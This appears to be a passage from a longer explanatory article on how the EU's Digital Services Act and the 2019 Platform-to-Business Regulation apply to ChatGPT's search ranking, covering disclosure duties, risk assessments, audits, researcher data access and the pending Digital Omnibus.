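The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and researchers more information about search rankings than it gives the public. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. But *DSA decoded # 10* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that this duty doesn't apply to search engines. Reddit therefore has to explain how it recommends posts, but the DSA doesn't require ChatGPT to publish a similar explanation of its search results.

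On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. As of early December 2026, the extra duties don't yet bind OpenAI, which has until January 2027 to comply.

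OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce risks to areas such as public health and elections. The law, reprinted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the company to consider how "any other relevant algorithmic system" contributes to those risks. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that this includes how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. On that reading, OpenAI would have to consider whether user signals push health answers towards unreliable pages, though the law doesn't prescribe the audit described above.

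It is less clear whether the duties cover ratings of whole answers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) reports that the designation covers search but leaves most of ChatGPT's conversations outside the law. Vermeulen and Lemoine respond that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The answer matters because preference tuning changes the model, not the search function.

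An independent auditor will check OpenAI's compliance every year. The Commission can order access to the algorithms and demand explanations of how they work and how OpenAI tests them. Approved researchers can request unpublished data to study these risks. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. Approved researchers could ask for the results of any on-and-off tests OpenAI has run, but they probably can't use this right to make the company run a new one. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

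If the largest search engines recommend content, they must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. This limits the use of a person's own data, but it doesn't remove the influence of popularity. Someone who chose that option could still see the vitamin D thread first because thousands of other people had clicked it.

An older law, the European Union's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, comes closer to requiring public disclosure. Search engines must publish the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of those parameters. These can include "specific signals incorporated into algorithms" and mechanisms that demote pages, so both clicks and a veto on unreliable pages could qualify. Companies don't have to disclose their algorithms, but they can't cite commercial interests to withhold the main parameters. The law probably applies to ChatGPT's search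 function, since the European Commission treats it as a search engine under the Digital Services Act.

OpenAI describes its search ranking only briefly in public. According to its transparency page, updated in May 2026, automated systems choose search results by considering "factors like user intent, relevance, and recency". The page lists the number of likes as a factor in ranking posts in OpenAI's Explore feed, but it doesn't mention clicks or ratings for search. OpenAI doesn't claim that the page is complete, so the omission doesn't prove that ChatGPT's search ignores user signals. When ChatGPT uses another company's search engine, that company's ranking also influences the order of the sources in the sidebar.

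The duty to publish ranking parameters may change. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would repeal the 2019 regulation. A compromise described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) would keep the regulation's article on ranking indefinitely, and the Council's presidency still supported that compromise in June. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the whole package on October 21, 2026. The European Parliament also has to approve the changes. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a page by Sweden's main business federation, reports that divisions within the Parliament's largest group have interrupted its negotiations. The current duty remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text.
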